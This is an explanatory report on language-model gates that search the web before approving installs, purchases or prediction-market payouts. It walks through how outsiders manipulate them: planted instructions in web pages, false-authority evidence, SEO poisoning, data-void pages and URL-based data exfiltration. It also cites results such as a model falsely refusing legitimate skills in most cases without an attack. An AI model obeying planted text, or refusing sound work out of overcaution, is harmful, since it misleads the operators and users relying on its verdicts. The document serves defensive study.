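# Manipulating AI gatekeepers that search the web before approving an action

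## What is a gate that reads the web, and how can outsiders influence it?

A gate is an automated check that approves or refuses an action before it happens. Most gates follow fixed rules. For example, a phone refuses an app that lacks a valid digital signature, or a bank's software holds a card payment from an unusual country. In a newer kind of gate, a language model searches the open web and decides based on what it finds. Such a gate can handle questions that no written rule covers, such as whether a little-known program is safe to install, whether an advertiser is genuine, or whether the event behind a bet has taken place. However, anyone can publish on the web the gate searches, including people who stand to gain from its decision.

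### The parts of a gate

A language model is a program that produces text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, where it learns to predict what comes next, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Its knowledge ends where the training text ends, so on its own it has no information about an add-on that appeared last week.

The model searches the web through a tool, which its developers describe to it in words. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, ordinary software around the model runs the request and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. OpenAI's developer documentation lists three such requests: search the web, open a page, and look for something within a page. In the company's main programming interface, the model can choose whether to search at all. The operator, meaning whoever runs the gate,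 can name up to 100 web domains that the search must stay within or up to 100 that it must skip, adjust how much of the results the model sees, and decide whether the tool may fetch live pages or only stored ones.

The search tool returns a ranked list of results. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on search results into which they had inserted false content. They describe each result as having four parts: the address, the title, the snippet (the short summary that a search engine shows with each result) and, when the tool can get it, the text of the page. About 30 per cent of the ordinary results they stored had only a snippet or little more, because of paywalls and barriers against automated copying. Anthropic's documentation for its own search tool also lists the date when the site last changed.

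A page's publisher influences nearly all of this. The publisher picks the title, writes the text, and can often supply the snippet through a description field that visitors to the page don't see. The search engine controls the ranking.

### One decision, from request to verdict

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in steps and operates other software. For example, an agent that keeps the books for a small company might find an add-on that reads invoices from photographs. A gate must approve the add-on before the agent can install it. The gate uses a second language model, whose only job is to judge from the add-on's reputation whether it is safe.

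To request a decision, the agent's software pauses the installation and sends the gate the add-on's name, its publisher, the source of the file and the agent's intended use for it. The gate's model turns these into a search query, probably the add-on's name and a word or two about safety.

Chen and colleagues set their search tool to return at most ten results per query, which is generous for an obscure invoice reader. The results might include the publisher's own page, a listing in an add-on store, a blog review and a forum thread. The model can open some of these or search again, though models differ a good deal in how much of this they do. Chen and colleagues compared the habits of three relatively resistant models, whose average number of searches per case ranged from 1.36 for GPT-5.4-mini to 4.90 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A model can easily base its verdict on one search and a handful of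 pages.

The model then weighs what it has read, including who the publisher seems to be, whether several sources agree, and whether anybody has complained of stolen passwords. Finally, it writes a one-word verdict, which conventional code uses to allow or stop the installation. The code receives only the verdict, not the pages or any doubts the model had about a source.

That last step separates a gate from the chatbots and search assistants that most researchers study. Chen and colleagues mainly measured whether a model would recommend an attacker's product to a user, who could still ignore the advice. They came closest to testing a gate in a smaller side test, where the recommendation was a command to install an add-on. Their results are good evidence about how models read search results but somewhat weaker evidence about gates, because a gate answers a narrower question and its operator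 can write stricter instructions for it.

The invoice reader is an invented example, but the danger is real. OpenClaw is an open-source agent whose users extend it with add-ons called skills. According to a report by the security company Acronis, more than 575 malicious skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS (Pogorelec, 2026, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*).

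### Two kinds of error, and who profits from each

A false approval happens when the gate permits an action that it should have refused. For example, the gate lets in the invoice reader, which then steals the company's bank credentials. Scammers are the obvious beneficiaries, but the seller of a useless product who wants an advertisement to run, or a gambler who wants a payout on something that never happened, could also benefit.

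A false refusal happens when the gate blocks an action it should have permitted. In this example, the add-on is sound and its honest publisher loses a customer, which benefits a competitor. A false refusal can also benefit a censor, who may want a private company's software to block a privacy tool or links to a newspaper. False refusals tend to attract less notice because the agent picks a different add-on and continues the bookkeeping, so nothing visibly goes wrong.

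Models can err by accepting too much or by rejecting too much. In Chen and colleagues' install test, GPT-5.4-mini accepted a made-up skill in all ten attacked cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its skills in eight of the ten cases without an attack.

A little arithmetic shows how the two errors trade off. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the add-on is harmful. Let L be the loss if the company installs a harmful add-on, and B the benefit that it gives up by turning away a sound one. Approval makes sense when the expected loss is smaller than the expected benefit:

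p × L < (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to p < B / (B + L).

Suppose that a theft of credentials would do 99 times as much harm as the add-on would do good. The gate should then approve only if p is below 1 per cent, whether or not the model does this sum explicitly. An outsider can therefore change the decision without making the model believe anything outlandish. If the honest evidence puts p at 2 per cent, planted praise that lowers it to half a per cent produces a false approval, while a rumour that raises p from an honest half a per cent to 2 per cent produces a false refusal.

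### Fail open and fail closed

Often there is hardly any evidence to weigh. The invoice reader may be three days old, and the search may return only the publisher's own page. A gate that approves anyway fails open, and one that refuses fails closed. The same terms apply when a gate finds plenty of material but remains unsure.

Attackers can exploit either default. A gate that fails open will approve a malicious add-on that is too new for anyone to have written about, so the scammer doesn't need to publish anything. A gate that fails closed will block that add-on, but it will also turn away every honest newcomer. Because it rejects add-ons it finds no information about, it creates demand for planted praise. It also makes it easier for a competitor or a censor to get an add-on blocked, since they only need to raise enough doubt to leave the model undecided.

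A failed search is also different from one that finds nothing, but poorly written software can confuse the two. When Anthropic's search tool hits an error, such as a limit on the number of requests, the API still returns a response. Software that checks only for a response could treat the failed search as a clean record, and a gate that fails open would then approve the action.

As a middle course, a gate can ask a person. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes such a safeguard in ChatGPT. When the software detects that an agent is about to pass information from a conversation to a third party, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and has the agent look for another way. But a gate that refers every unfamiliar add-on to a person brings back the work it is meant to save, and people who get many such questions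 may stop reading them.

### Three routes of influence

An outsider can influence the gate by giving the model instructions, feeding it false evidence, or exploiting the delay before search results reflect events.

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model will read as data, in the hope that the model obeys them. In the running example, the add-on's publisher would include text on a web page telling the gate's model to approve. This can work because a language model receives its operator's instructions and its search results as the same kind of text. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but training does not guarantee that they will. In a post about the security of its Atlas browser, OpenAI describes the aim as overriding the user's intent with the attacker's. According to the company, early attackers could simply edit a Wikipedia article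 to include direct instructions, and models with no training against such tricks often followed them. Newer models resist crude orders better, and attackers have moved towards the methods of con artists, giving plausible context and claiming authority.

In evidence manipulation, the planted pages contain false evidence but no instructions. They may supply made-up facts, invent an institution, or appear to be several unrelated sites that all praise the same invoice reader. The model weighs this evidence, as its operator asked, and reaches the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may reject a planted order and still accept a planted fact, so resistance to one is little evidence of resistance to the other. In their tests, averaged over the 13 models, hidden orders succeeded in 0.3 per cent of cases and a chain of false authorities citing one another succeeded in 37.2 per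 cent.

These two routes have begun to overlap. OpenAI reports that filters placed between an agent and the outside world usually miss the more developed injection attacks, because detecting them becomes "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation". An instruction embedded in a convincing false story is partly an instruction and partly evidence. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. An operator can try to make a model ignore instructions in search results, but a model that ignored the facts there would have no reason to search.

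An outsider can exploit the delay in search results without planting a page. A search engine answers from its index, a stored record of web pages, which lags behind events because someone must first publish a page about them and the index must then add it. The publisher of the invoice reader could let it earn honest praise for months, then release an update that steals credentials. Until someone notices and publishes a warning, and the index includes it, a search returns sincere reviews of the earlier version. In a similar case, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers had copied existing skills and only later added code to steal credentials, and that one family of malicious skills had reached 1.7 million downloads. The delay can also hurt the innocent, as when a newspaper withdraws a false accusation but the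 index still holds the old version. If an operator restricts the search tool to stored pages, the gate depends even more on how recently those pages were updated.

### How this differs from tampering with the gate

These routes all leave the gate itself unchanged. An outsider who publishes a web page changes only what the gate reads on a particular occasion. Changing how the gate decides would require, for example, breaking into the operator's servers to rewrite the gate's code or slipping doctored examples into the model's training data. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their attacker can publish pages but cannot alter the search engine's ranking method, does not control trusted sites such as Wikipedia or government domains, and has no access to the model's instructions, memory or internal reasoning.

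A bad decision caused by a planted review can be harder to investigate than one caused by a break-in, because there may be no altered file to find or security hole to close. The code is intact, the model followed its instructions, and the page containing the review could be gone the next day. An operator who keeps no copy of what the model read may be unable to tell manipulation from an ordinary mistake.

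An outsider must first get the page in front of the model. Chen and colleagues bypassed this step in their experiments by ensuring that planted content always appeared in the results for the queries under attack. Their success rates therefore apply to attackers whose pages already appear in the results, and on the live web many would fail to get that far.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

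A user can disregard bad advice from a misled chatbot. Agents that buy, install and send things remove some of that protection, and they are reaching ordinary consumers. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December 2026 that dots, the company's always-on personal agents, had become available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. A dot can notice that a television its user bought has dropped in price, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States can approve purchases by their dots, and that dots will soon have their own email addresses.

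OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check on every purchase that an agent makes through the company's payment service, and its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts. Such checks need not search the web. But an agent that shops or installs software will keep encountering unfamiliar sellers and programs, and for many of them the web is the only place where a gate could look up a reputation.

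## Which systems already decide this way?

ChatGPT already has a gate that checks a record of the web before an agent acts, but no language model makes the decision. The best-documented gates in which a model searches and then decides come from betting, where companies and researchers have tested language models as referees. Delphi, a new platform, pays out based on a model's answer. Most of the other systems are experiments or leave the final decision to people.

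### OpenAI's link check

When an agent opens a link, the website receives the full URL, which its owner can usually read in the server's logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how attackers can use this to steal data. Instructions planted in web content get the model to request a URL with private information from the conversation added to the end, such as the user's email address, and the attacker reads it in the logs. The user may not notice, because the request can happen in the background when the agent loads an image.

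As a defence, OpenAI checks the exact address of a page before an agent fetches it automatically. Software looks for the address in an index built by a crawler, a program that scans public pages and records what it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the address is in the index, the agent may load it. If it isn't, the software either has the agent try a different website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation.

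The rule limits leaks because an address newly built to contain a user's private data has probably never appeared in public. OpenAI says an address that the crawler found independently of the conversation is "much less likely" to contain that user's data.

OpenAI considered letting agents open links only to well-known sites, but decided this was not enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other sites, so a link can start on a trusted site and end on an attacker's. A strict list would also exclude much of the ordinary web and cause frequent false alarms, which can train people to click through warnings without thinking.

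The company claims only that the check stops an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. A page at an approved address may still contain falsehoods, harmful instructions, or attempts to trick the user.

The rule checks an index and doesn't rely on a model's judgment, so persuasive writing has no effect on it. An outsider can still get a page's address into the index by publishing the page and waiting for the crawler, and the agent may then read whatever the page contains. The rule also blocks honest pages that are too new to have been crawled, though the user can overrule it.

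### Language models as betting referees

A prediction market sells contracts on events. A typical contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so somebody has to establish what happened before anyone gets paid. Some markets run on a blockchain, a shared ledger with programs that pay out automatically. These programs can't look up the news, so they rely on a mechanism called an oracle to supply the answer.

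An oracle is a gate on payouts. A gate that refuses an add-on leaves things as they were, but an oracle that refuses to pay the people who bet on Yes pays the people who bet on No. Somebody therefore profits from either error, and the oracle's only neutral answer is that it is too early to tell.

The largest prediction markets still rely on people. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, has an internal team that checks outcomes against sources named in advance, as Kota (2026) explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, uses an oracle from the UMA project. A proposer puts down a deposit and states the outcome, which stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days. If somebody does, holders of UMA's digital token vote. Polymarket can restrict proposing to an approved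 list, which had 177 addresses in November 2025, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025).

UMA (2025) also built the Optimistic Truth Bot to do the proposer's job. One component receives each question and chooses how to answer it. Open-ended questions go to Perplexity, an AI service that searches the web and combines what it finds. For sports results and asset prices, the bot writes code that queries a data source directly. Another component then looks for signs of invented facts, compares the answer with the market's current prices, and can send the question back for another attempt.

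The bot posted its recommendations on X while humans continued to make the actual proposals. It was right in about 78 per cent of more than 3,000 markets. Accuracy rose to 95 per cent when UMA counted only the markets that ended in Yes or No, excluding those where the right answer was "too early" or an even split. In UMA's human-run system, 98.2 per cent of proposals went unchallenged, although an unchallenged proposal can still be wrong.

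Chainlink, a company that supplies outside data to blockchain programs, has tested a similar design. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a system that works in three steps:

1. A model rewrites the market's question with explicit dates, which improved accuracy because language models are poor at keeping track of when a source was written.
2. A search service such as Perplexity or Google's Gemini finds sources, and the software downloads the full text of the pages it cites instead of relying on excerpts.
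3. A model reads that text and gives an outcome, along with written reasoning that people can inspect later.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the system gave the right answer for 89.3 per cent of 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. It scored 99.7 per cent on sports, 85.0 per cent on cryptocurrency and 84.3 per cent on politics. It had trouble with questions that require counting, such as whether Elon Musk posted about Dogecoin more than three times in March. News articles seldom record such counts.

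Kota gives two reasons why these figures may overstate the system's performance. Chainlink did not screen out events that the model's training data might have covered, and it tested only markets with more than $100,000 in trading, which tend to get plenty of news coverage.

According to Chainlink's *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets*, its conventional data feeds already settle Polymarket's short-term bets on cryptocurrency prices. The company says it "is building" an oracle that draws on AI models for questions about matters such as geopolitics.

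### How accurate are they?

Kota ran the most informative test, using 1,189 Kalshi questions whose markets closed in May 2025 or later, a cutoff chosen to fall after the models' training ended. For each question, the search engine Exa returned up to ten sources, and a filter removed anything published more than a day after the market's resolution date. Three models then read the same material and answered Yes or No. They were GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B according to the paper's text, but the results tables list the first as GPT-4o.

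Each of the three models matched Kalshi's official outcome on 81 to 82 per cent of questions. Always answering No would have scored 59 per cent. A majority vote of the models scored 82.93 per cent, and a vote weighted by each model's stated confidence scored 83.43 per cent.

If the models had made their mistakes independently, voting would have helped much more. With a probability p of 0.82 that each model is right, the chance that at least two of the three are right is:

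p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 0.91

The vote fell well short of 91 per cent because the models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77 per cent of the time.

The shared search results explain part of this. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. The search returned ten sources that listed hosts, none of which mentioned Powell, and all three models answered No, but he did host. Another question was whether the S&P 500 share index would pass a certain level during 2025. The search found only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and the models took the lack of later reports as a sign that the index had never reached that level. Nobody had planted anything in either case, but a planted page would reach all three models in the same way, so adding models that share one set of search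 results offers little protection against it.

Kota also tried a debate, in which each model saw the other two models' reasoning and could change its answer before the final vote. Accuracy was only 76.11 per cent. Kota attributes this to confident but mistaken arguments that led models to abandon correct answers, but the thesis's counts make this doubtful. The models changed 88 of 3,567 individual answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. A net loss of two answers can't explain a drop of about seven percentage points. The models must have been less accurate in the debate even before they saw one another's reasoning, perhaps because the prompts were different.

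Agreement among the models was a much better sign of accuracy, especially when their average confidence was also high. The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote without debate.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three models agree | 97.87% of 563 questions | 75.42% of 415 questions |
| Two against one | 56.52% of 46 questions | 58.18% of 165 questions |

Kota therefore suggests settling a market automatically only when all three models agree with high confidence. That rule would have covered 47 per cent of the questions, with about 12 wrong payouts among the 563, and left the rest to people. The cut-off for high confidence was the median for these same questions, so the rule might do somewhat worse on new ones. It could also fail under attack, since three models that read the same convincing false page might agree with high confidence.

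ResolveX, a prototype in Chainlink's project directory, uses a simpler version of this rule. It runs on a test network and uses Gemini to search Google, then settles the market at once if the model outputs a confidence of at least 90 per cent. Otherwise a dispute process begins. Because ResolveX uses only one model, disagreement between models can't provide a warning, as it did in Kota's test.

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested models on harder cases, using 259 Polymarket markets that had been disputed and had reached a final outcome. Five models with web search each judged every market three times, and the majority answer counted as the model's verdict. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA's final resolution in 89.58 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.03 per cent, and a version of GPT-4o built for search in 71.43 per cent.

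These figures measure agreement with UMA, which may have been wrong. The best-known dispute was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which several news outlets called a suit, but UMA's voters decided that it wasn't one. A model that answered No got a point for agreeing with them. Voters also sometimes have money at stake. *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a *Wall Street Journal* analysis which found that the people ruling on contested bets had often bet in the same markets.

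Another problem with the experiment is that the models' searches could have turned up news of UMA's decision. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before the decision, but did nothing else to enforce this. Kota's date filter was a stronger safeguard.

Newer models would probably score higher than any of these. But the experimenters used the web as they found it and planted no false pages, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how the same system would do against somebody trying to win a bet by deceiving it.

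### The case for AI judges

The Stanford political economist Andrew Hall proposes using language models to settle prediction markets in *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an essay for a16z crypto, the blockchain investment division of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Whoever creates a market would choose a particular version of a model and write its prompt in advance. A blockchain would record both, so that nobody could change them after trading began. Bettors could inspect the model, the prompt and the permitted sources, and avoid the market if they disliked them.

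Hall argues that such a judge would be more neutral than the voters who settle disputes now, because a model owns no tokens, has no bet on the outcome and can't take a bribe. It would sometimes make mistakes, but Hall thinks predictability matters more than perfection, since bettors could learn the model's tendencies and allow for them in the prices they pay.

This is a good argument against conflicts of interest among voters, but it is weaker against planted content, because fixing the model and the prompt does not fix the pages the model will find. Bettors can allow for a known bias, but not for a false story that appears on the day of settlement. Publishing the prompt and the list of sources also lets a manipulator see which sources matter. Hall concedes that an adversary could plant stories in the sources a prompt names, and that this would be expensive with major outlets but might be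 feasible with smaller ones. Hall recommends using many different sources.

Hall advises technology companies and works with the research lab of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a firm that would benefit if the idea catches on. Its crypto arm, a16z crypto, led a $43 million funding round in 2023 and a $16.7 million round in October 2025 for Gensyn, the company behind Delphi, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz also co-led a $300 million round for Kalshi, as Bloomberg's *Kalshi Fields Investor Offers at More Than $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reports. These investments don't refute Hall's reasoning, but they are a reason to want evidence from people with less at stake.

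Gensyn has tried to put the argument on a mathematical footing. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* proposes that a model should give the first answer and that token holders could overturn it only with a large majority. Let ε be the probability that the model is wrong and α the share of the vote needed to overturn its answer. If the model is right, a dishonest group needs a share α of the vote to impose a false outcome. If the model is wrong, the group needs only 1 − α to block the correction. Gensyn defines the system's vulnerability as the larger of two quantities:

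(1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα

As α rises, the first falls and the second grows, so the best threshold is where they are equal, at α = 1 − ε, which gives a vulnerability of ε(1 − ε). For a model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, overturning its answer should take 95 per cent of the vote, and the vulnerability is 4.75 per cent. For an oracle whose first answer bettors can influence, Gensyn calculates that no threshold brings the vulnerability below 50 per cent.

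The result depends on the first answer being independent of who has bet what. UMA's bot would not meet that condition, because it compares its answers with market prices. More importantly, the calculation treats ε as fixed. A bettor who plants pages that the model will read may raise ε for that market. The 95 per cent threshold then works against honest voters, because 5 per cent of the vote is enough to keep a wrong answer in place. Gensyn acknowledges that manipulated sources are a serious problem and leaves them to future work.

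### Delphi, a market that an AI judge settles

Delphi opened on 22 April 2026. At launch, anyone could trade, but only invited users could create markets. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* reports that the platform is now live on the company's main network. A market's creator chooses a model from a list and writes the settlement prompt, starting from a template that covers definitions, sources and edge cases. The creator receives 1.5 per cent of the trading volume once the market settles.

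Creators can choose a commercial model, which is fast but may not give the same answer twice, or an open model that runs in Gensyn's software, which guarantees that anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same result.

These options also differ in how the evidence reaches the model. With a repeatable model, the creator looks up the data by hand from the sources named in the prompt, according to Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works*, part of the documentation for Delphi's test version. Gensyn's *Settling a Market* says that a commercial model can fetch the data itself, and the creator then pastes in the model's output and selects the outcome it indicates.

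Repeating the calculation therefore proves only that the model gave a certain answer to a certain text, not that the text was accurate or complete. This matters because people who create markets on Delphi also hold a position in them, so the person who gathers the evidence may have money on the result. Gensyn says the judge can still be wrong, but its design makes it possible to trace a bad settlement to a specific prompt, model and run.

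### Open search and submitted pages

Delphi's repeatable models never search. They read what somebody hands them, and many other automated checks work the same way.

Advertisement review is the most familiar example. Large platforms such as Google and Meta screen ads before they run, mostly by automated means, and the screening can cover the page an ad links to. When a language model decides whether an ad may run, the advertiser supplies nearly everything the model reads, so a dishonest advertiser can put instructions for the model in the ad or on the linked page. This check is an open-search gate only if the model also looks up the advertiser's reputation elsewhere.

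Fact-checking bots search the web, but they usually can't approve or refuse anything. On X, users can ask the chatbot Grok whether a post is true, and it can look for evidence on the web and in other posts, but its reply doesn't remove the post. X also lets AI programs draft Community Notes, which add context beneath posts, but a note appears only after human contributors who usually disagree with one another have rated it helpful. Such a bot would become a gatekeeper if a platform let it decide whether a post stayed up.

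Even without that power, an unreliable summary can influence people who are about to act. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) describes AI-written news timelines on Polymarket that refer to stories that do not exist. The timelines are not used to settle bets, but bettors may rely on them.

Agents that install software are closer to the gates in this report. A coding agent often needs a package, a ready-made piece of code from a public collection, and may search the web for a suitable one before installing it. Usually the same model that looks for the package also judges whether it is safe. The install test by Chen and colleagues imitated this situation with add-ons for OpenClaw. Other tools scan the package's own files instead of searching the web, so they check submitted material, as advertisement review does.

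A gatekeeper that reads only a submitted page is vulnerable mainly to the applicant, who controls almost all of the evidence. A victim's warning on another site will never reach the model, but a competitor also has little opportunity to interfere. Searching the open web lets a gatekeeper find that warning, but it also gives strangers, not just the applicant, a way to manipulate the decision.

Some gates fall between these two types because they read only sources that somebody named in advance. This stops most strangers from feeding them false information, but it gives attackers a reason to tamper with the named sources. a16z crypto cites a bet on territory in Ukraine that depended on a particular online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result.

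## How does planted content reach the gate?

A planted page can affect a gate's decision only if the gate's search returns it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, express this as a product. Let E be the event that a search returns the planted text, and M the event that the model's answer then mentions whatever the attacker is promoting. In their experiments M never happened without E, so:

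Pr(M) = Pr(E) × Pr(M | E)

Chen and colleagues measured something close to the last term, because they inserted their false pages directly into the search results. Pr(E) depends on the search engine. An attacker can raise it by getting a new page to rank highly, or by choosing a subject that few other pages cover. The attacker can also alter a page that the gate already reads.

### Ranking and its abuse

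A search engine ranks pages separately for each query, using signals such as how well a page's text matches the query and how many other sites link to the page. A gate that requests ten results doesn't receive the eleventh unless it searches again. Search engine optimisation, or SEO, means moving a page up this ranking, and most of it is legitimate. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that the industry earns more than $80 billion a year, which suggests that the top places are hard to get.

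SEO poisoning is the abuse of these methods to make harmful or deceptive pages rank highly. Google's spam policies forbid many such practices, including buying links, adding pages to hacked sites, and taking over the expired web address of, say, a medical charity. Many of these practices fake or borrow a good reputation. Google may demote or remove offending sites, but this protects a gate only if it happens before the gate searches. A gate that uses another company's search tool depends on that company's rules instead.

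A newer form of the same trade aims to get AI systems to repeat a page's claims, whether or not anybody visits the page. Marketers call the legitimate version generative engine optimisation. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, showed that text on a website could lead a model to favour the product described there. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) calls their paper one of the first comprehensive analyses of the problem. Nestaas and colleagues found it hard to separate marketing from abuse. Some of their attacks were obviously malicious, but others were persuasive text that fitted the user's question, which ordinary SEO encourages. To flag such a page as manipulation, a search company might have to work out whether its claims were true.

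The BBC journalist Thomas Germain gave the best-known demonstration in February 2026. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, he describes publishing a web page where he falsely claimed to be a champion hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Google's AI and ChatGPT repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not. In an interview with Scientific American, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain pointed out that people have always tricked search engines, but a search engine at least shows the page a claim comes from. A person who sees a boast on the boaster's own website can discount it. A gate also lacks this protection, because nobody looks at its search results before it decides.

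Google has since changed its definition of spam to mention attempts to manipulate AI-generated responses in Google Search. According to Gizmodo, the definition previously referred only to deceiving users and manipulating Google's search systems. PPC Land (2026) dates the change to 15 May 2026 and notes that it applies existing rules and adds no new ones.

### An experiment with 56 data voids

Presumably no other page ranked technology journalists by their appetite for hot dogs, so Germain's page had no competition. A search topic with little or no reliable content is called a data void. In a 2019 report for the research institute Data & Society, Golebiewski and boyd identified five kinds of data void in ordinary search engines. One kind occurs with breaking news, before reporters have written anything. Another occurs with newly invented terms, and a third with old terms that people still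 search for after experts have stopped using them. A fourth occurs when an unusual wording for a familiar idea leads to a separate set of pages with less content. The fifth involves loaded or conspiratorial questions that serious sources haven't answered.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test of what happens when people ask an AI system about such voids after somebody has filled them. The researchers, at New York University Abu Dhabi, wrote 90 false but harmless claims and kept 56, spread across the five kinds of void. One claim concerned "algorithmic sanctuary zones", an invented term for places free of sensors and tracking. Another explained why the small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all red. The team checked with ChatGPT that a web search found little or nothing on each subject, then published one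 page about it.

They also varied how visible each page was to search engines:

- Twenty pages had high visibility. They went onto a website more than six years old, which Google already indexed automatically.
- Twenty-one had medium visibility. They went onto brand-new sites, and the researchers submitted the addresses to Google by hand.
- Fifteen had low visibility. They also went onto brand-new sites, but the researchers left search engines to find them unaided.

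Twenty-five days after publication, the team asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each of the 56 subjects, once each in a neutral, an enthusiastic and a sceptical tone, which produced 504 answers. The team counted an attack as successful if the answer cited the planted page, used its content without citing it, or merely listed it as a source.

By that measure, 156 answers (31 per cent) were successes, and 144 of those were citations. The rate was 42.3 per cent without the low-visibility pages. The table shows the share of answers in which planted content appeared.

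| | High visibility | Medium visibility | Low visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |
| All three | 56% | 29% | 0% |

The low-visibility pages appeared in none of 135 answers, which is too many for chance to explain, but they may never have been indexed. Guerra and colleagues report that Google indexed the high- and medium-visibility pages within 48 hours, but report no such check for the low-visibility ones. No query could have returned pages that weren't indexed, so the result doesn't show that AI search products ignore obscure websites. The medium-visibility sites were just as new and also had no reputation, yet their pages appeared in 29 per cent of answers. A new site can therefore do harm once a search engine has indexed it.

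The 31 per cent figure also depends on how many pages the researchers put at each visibility level. It would have been lower with more low-visibility pages, and 42.3 per cent with none. Neither figure is the chance that an attack on a particular gate will work.

Guerra and colleagues found no significant difference between the three models overall, and their statistical test ruled out any model having twice or half the average odds of success. But their analysis assumed that visibility affects every model equally, and the table suggests that it doesn't. Gemini's success rate fell sharply between the old website and the new ones, while ChatGPT's hardly changed. Each figure is based on about 20 pages, so this evidence is tentative, but it gives operators a reason not to conclude too quickly that the choice of search product makes no difference.

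Pages with the same level of visibility also had very different results. One high-visibility page appeared in all nine answers about its subject and another in only one. After accounting for visibility, type of void and the other factors, the researchers attributed nearly 37 per cent of the remaining variation to unexplained differences between individual voids. Breaking-news voids had the best odds of success and loaded questions the worst. The way a page was written had no detectable effect. The researchers gave 46 pages, but not the other ten, features that earlier work had linked to more citations. They could rule out a doubling or halving of the odds, but not a smaller effect.

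The tone of a question made little difference to whether planted content appeared in the answer. It appeared in 34 per cent of answers to enthusiastic questions, 31 per cent of answers to neutral ones and 28 per cent of answers to sceptical ones, and chance could explain the differences. Tone had more effect on whether the model expressed doubt. Of the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page, only 26.8 per cent carried a warning or hedge, such as a remark that no other source confirmed the claim. The rate was 41 per cent for sceptical questions and 16 per cent for neutral ones. An operator can easily word a gate's instructions sceptically, but a hedge helps only if it changes the gate's verdict.

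In this study, an attack succeeded if planted content appeared in the answer, even if the answer quoted the page only to dismiss it. The rates are therefore better evidence about what reaches a model than about what persuades it. But each attacker had only one page, so Guerra and colleagues reasonably regard their results as a lower bound on what a coordinated campaign could do.

There is some evidence that this also happens outside experiments. Guerra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alyukov and colleagues in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, which examined why chatbots sometimes refer to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Alyukov and colleagues attributed this mainly to gaps in the available information, rather than to propagandists flooding the web to influence the models.

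### Why gates so often search in a void

ChatGPT users rarely ask about terms like "algorithmic sanctuary zones", so Guerra and colleagues had to assume that somebody had already introduced the user to the attacker's term, perhaps in a parents' forum or a WhatsApp group. Their experiment did not test this step. They say their results apply only to questions containing the term, which excludes someone who asks which supplements are safe for children without naming the attacker's invented brand.

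That assumption is nearly always true for a gate. The gate's model searches for the invoice reader by a name that the publisher chose, perhaps only last week. Unless the add-on shares its name with something better known, almost every matching page will come from the publisher or from someone the publisher has told about it. The same is true of a new advertiser, a recently registered shop, or a bet on an event that only a local newspaper covers.

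Ranking also matters less when little has been written about the subject. A page that praises an antivirus program has to compete with years of reviews in established magazines, but a page about a three-day-old add-on might rank first because no other page covers it. The attacker then only needs to get the page indexed, and the medium-visibility results suggest that using a new website doesn't make that much harder.

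In a follow-up test, Guerra and colleagues reworded each neutral question to include two more phrases typical of the planted page. Planted content then appeared in 39 per cent of answers, up from 31 per cent. They take this to suggest that disinformers could gain by coaching people in what to search for. A gate that builds its query from the applicant's product description may let the applicant influence the search in a similar way, although nobody has tested this on a gate.

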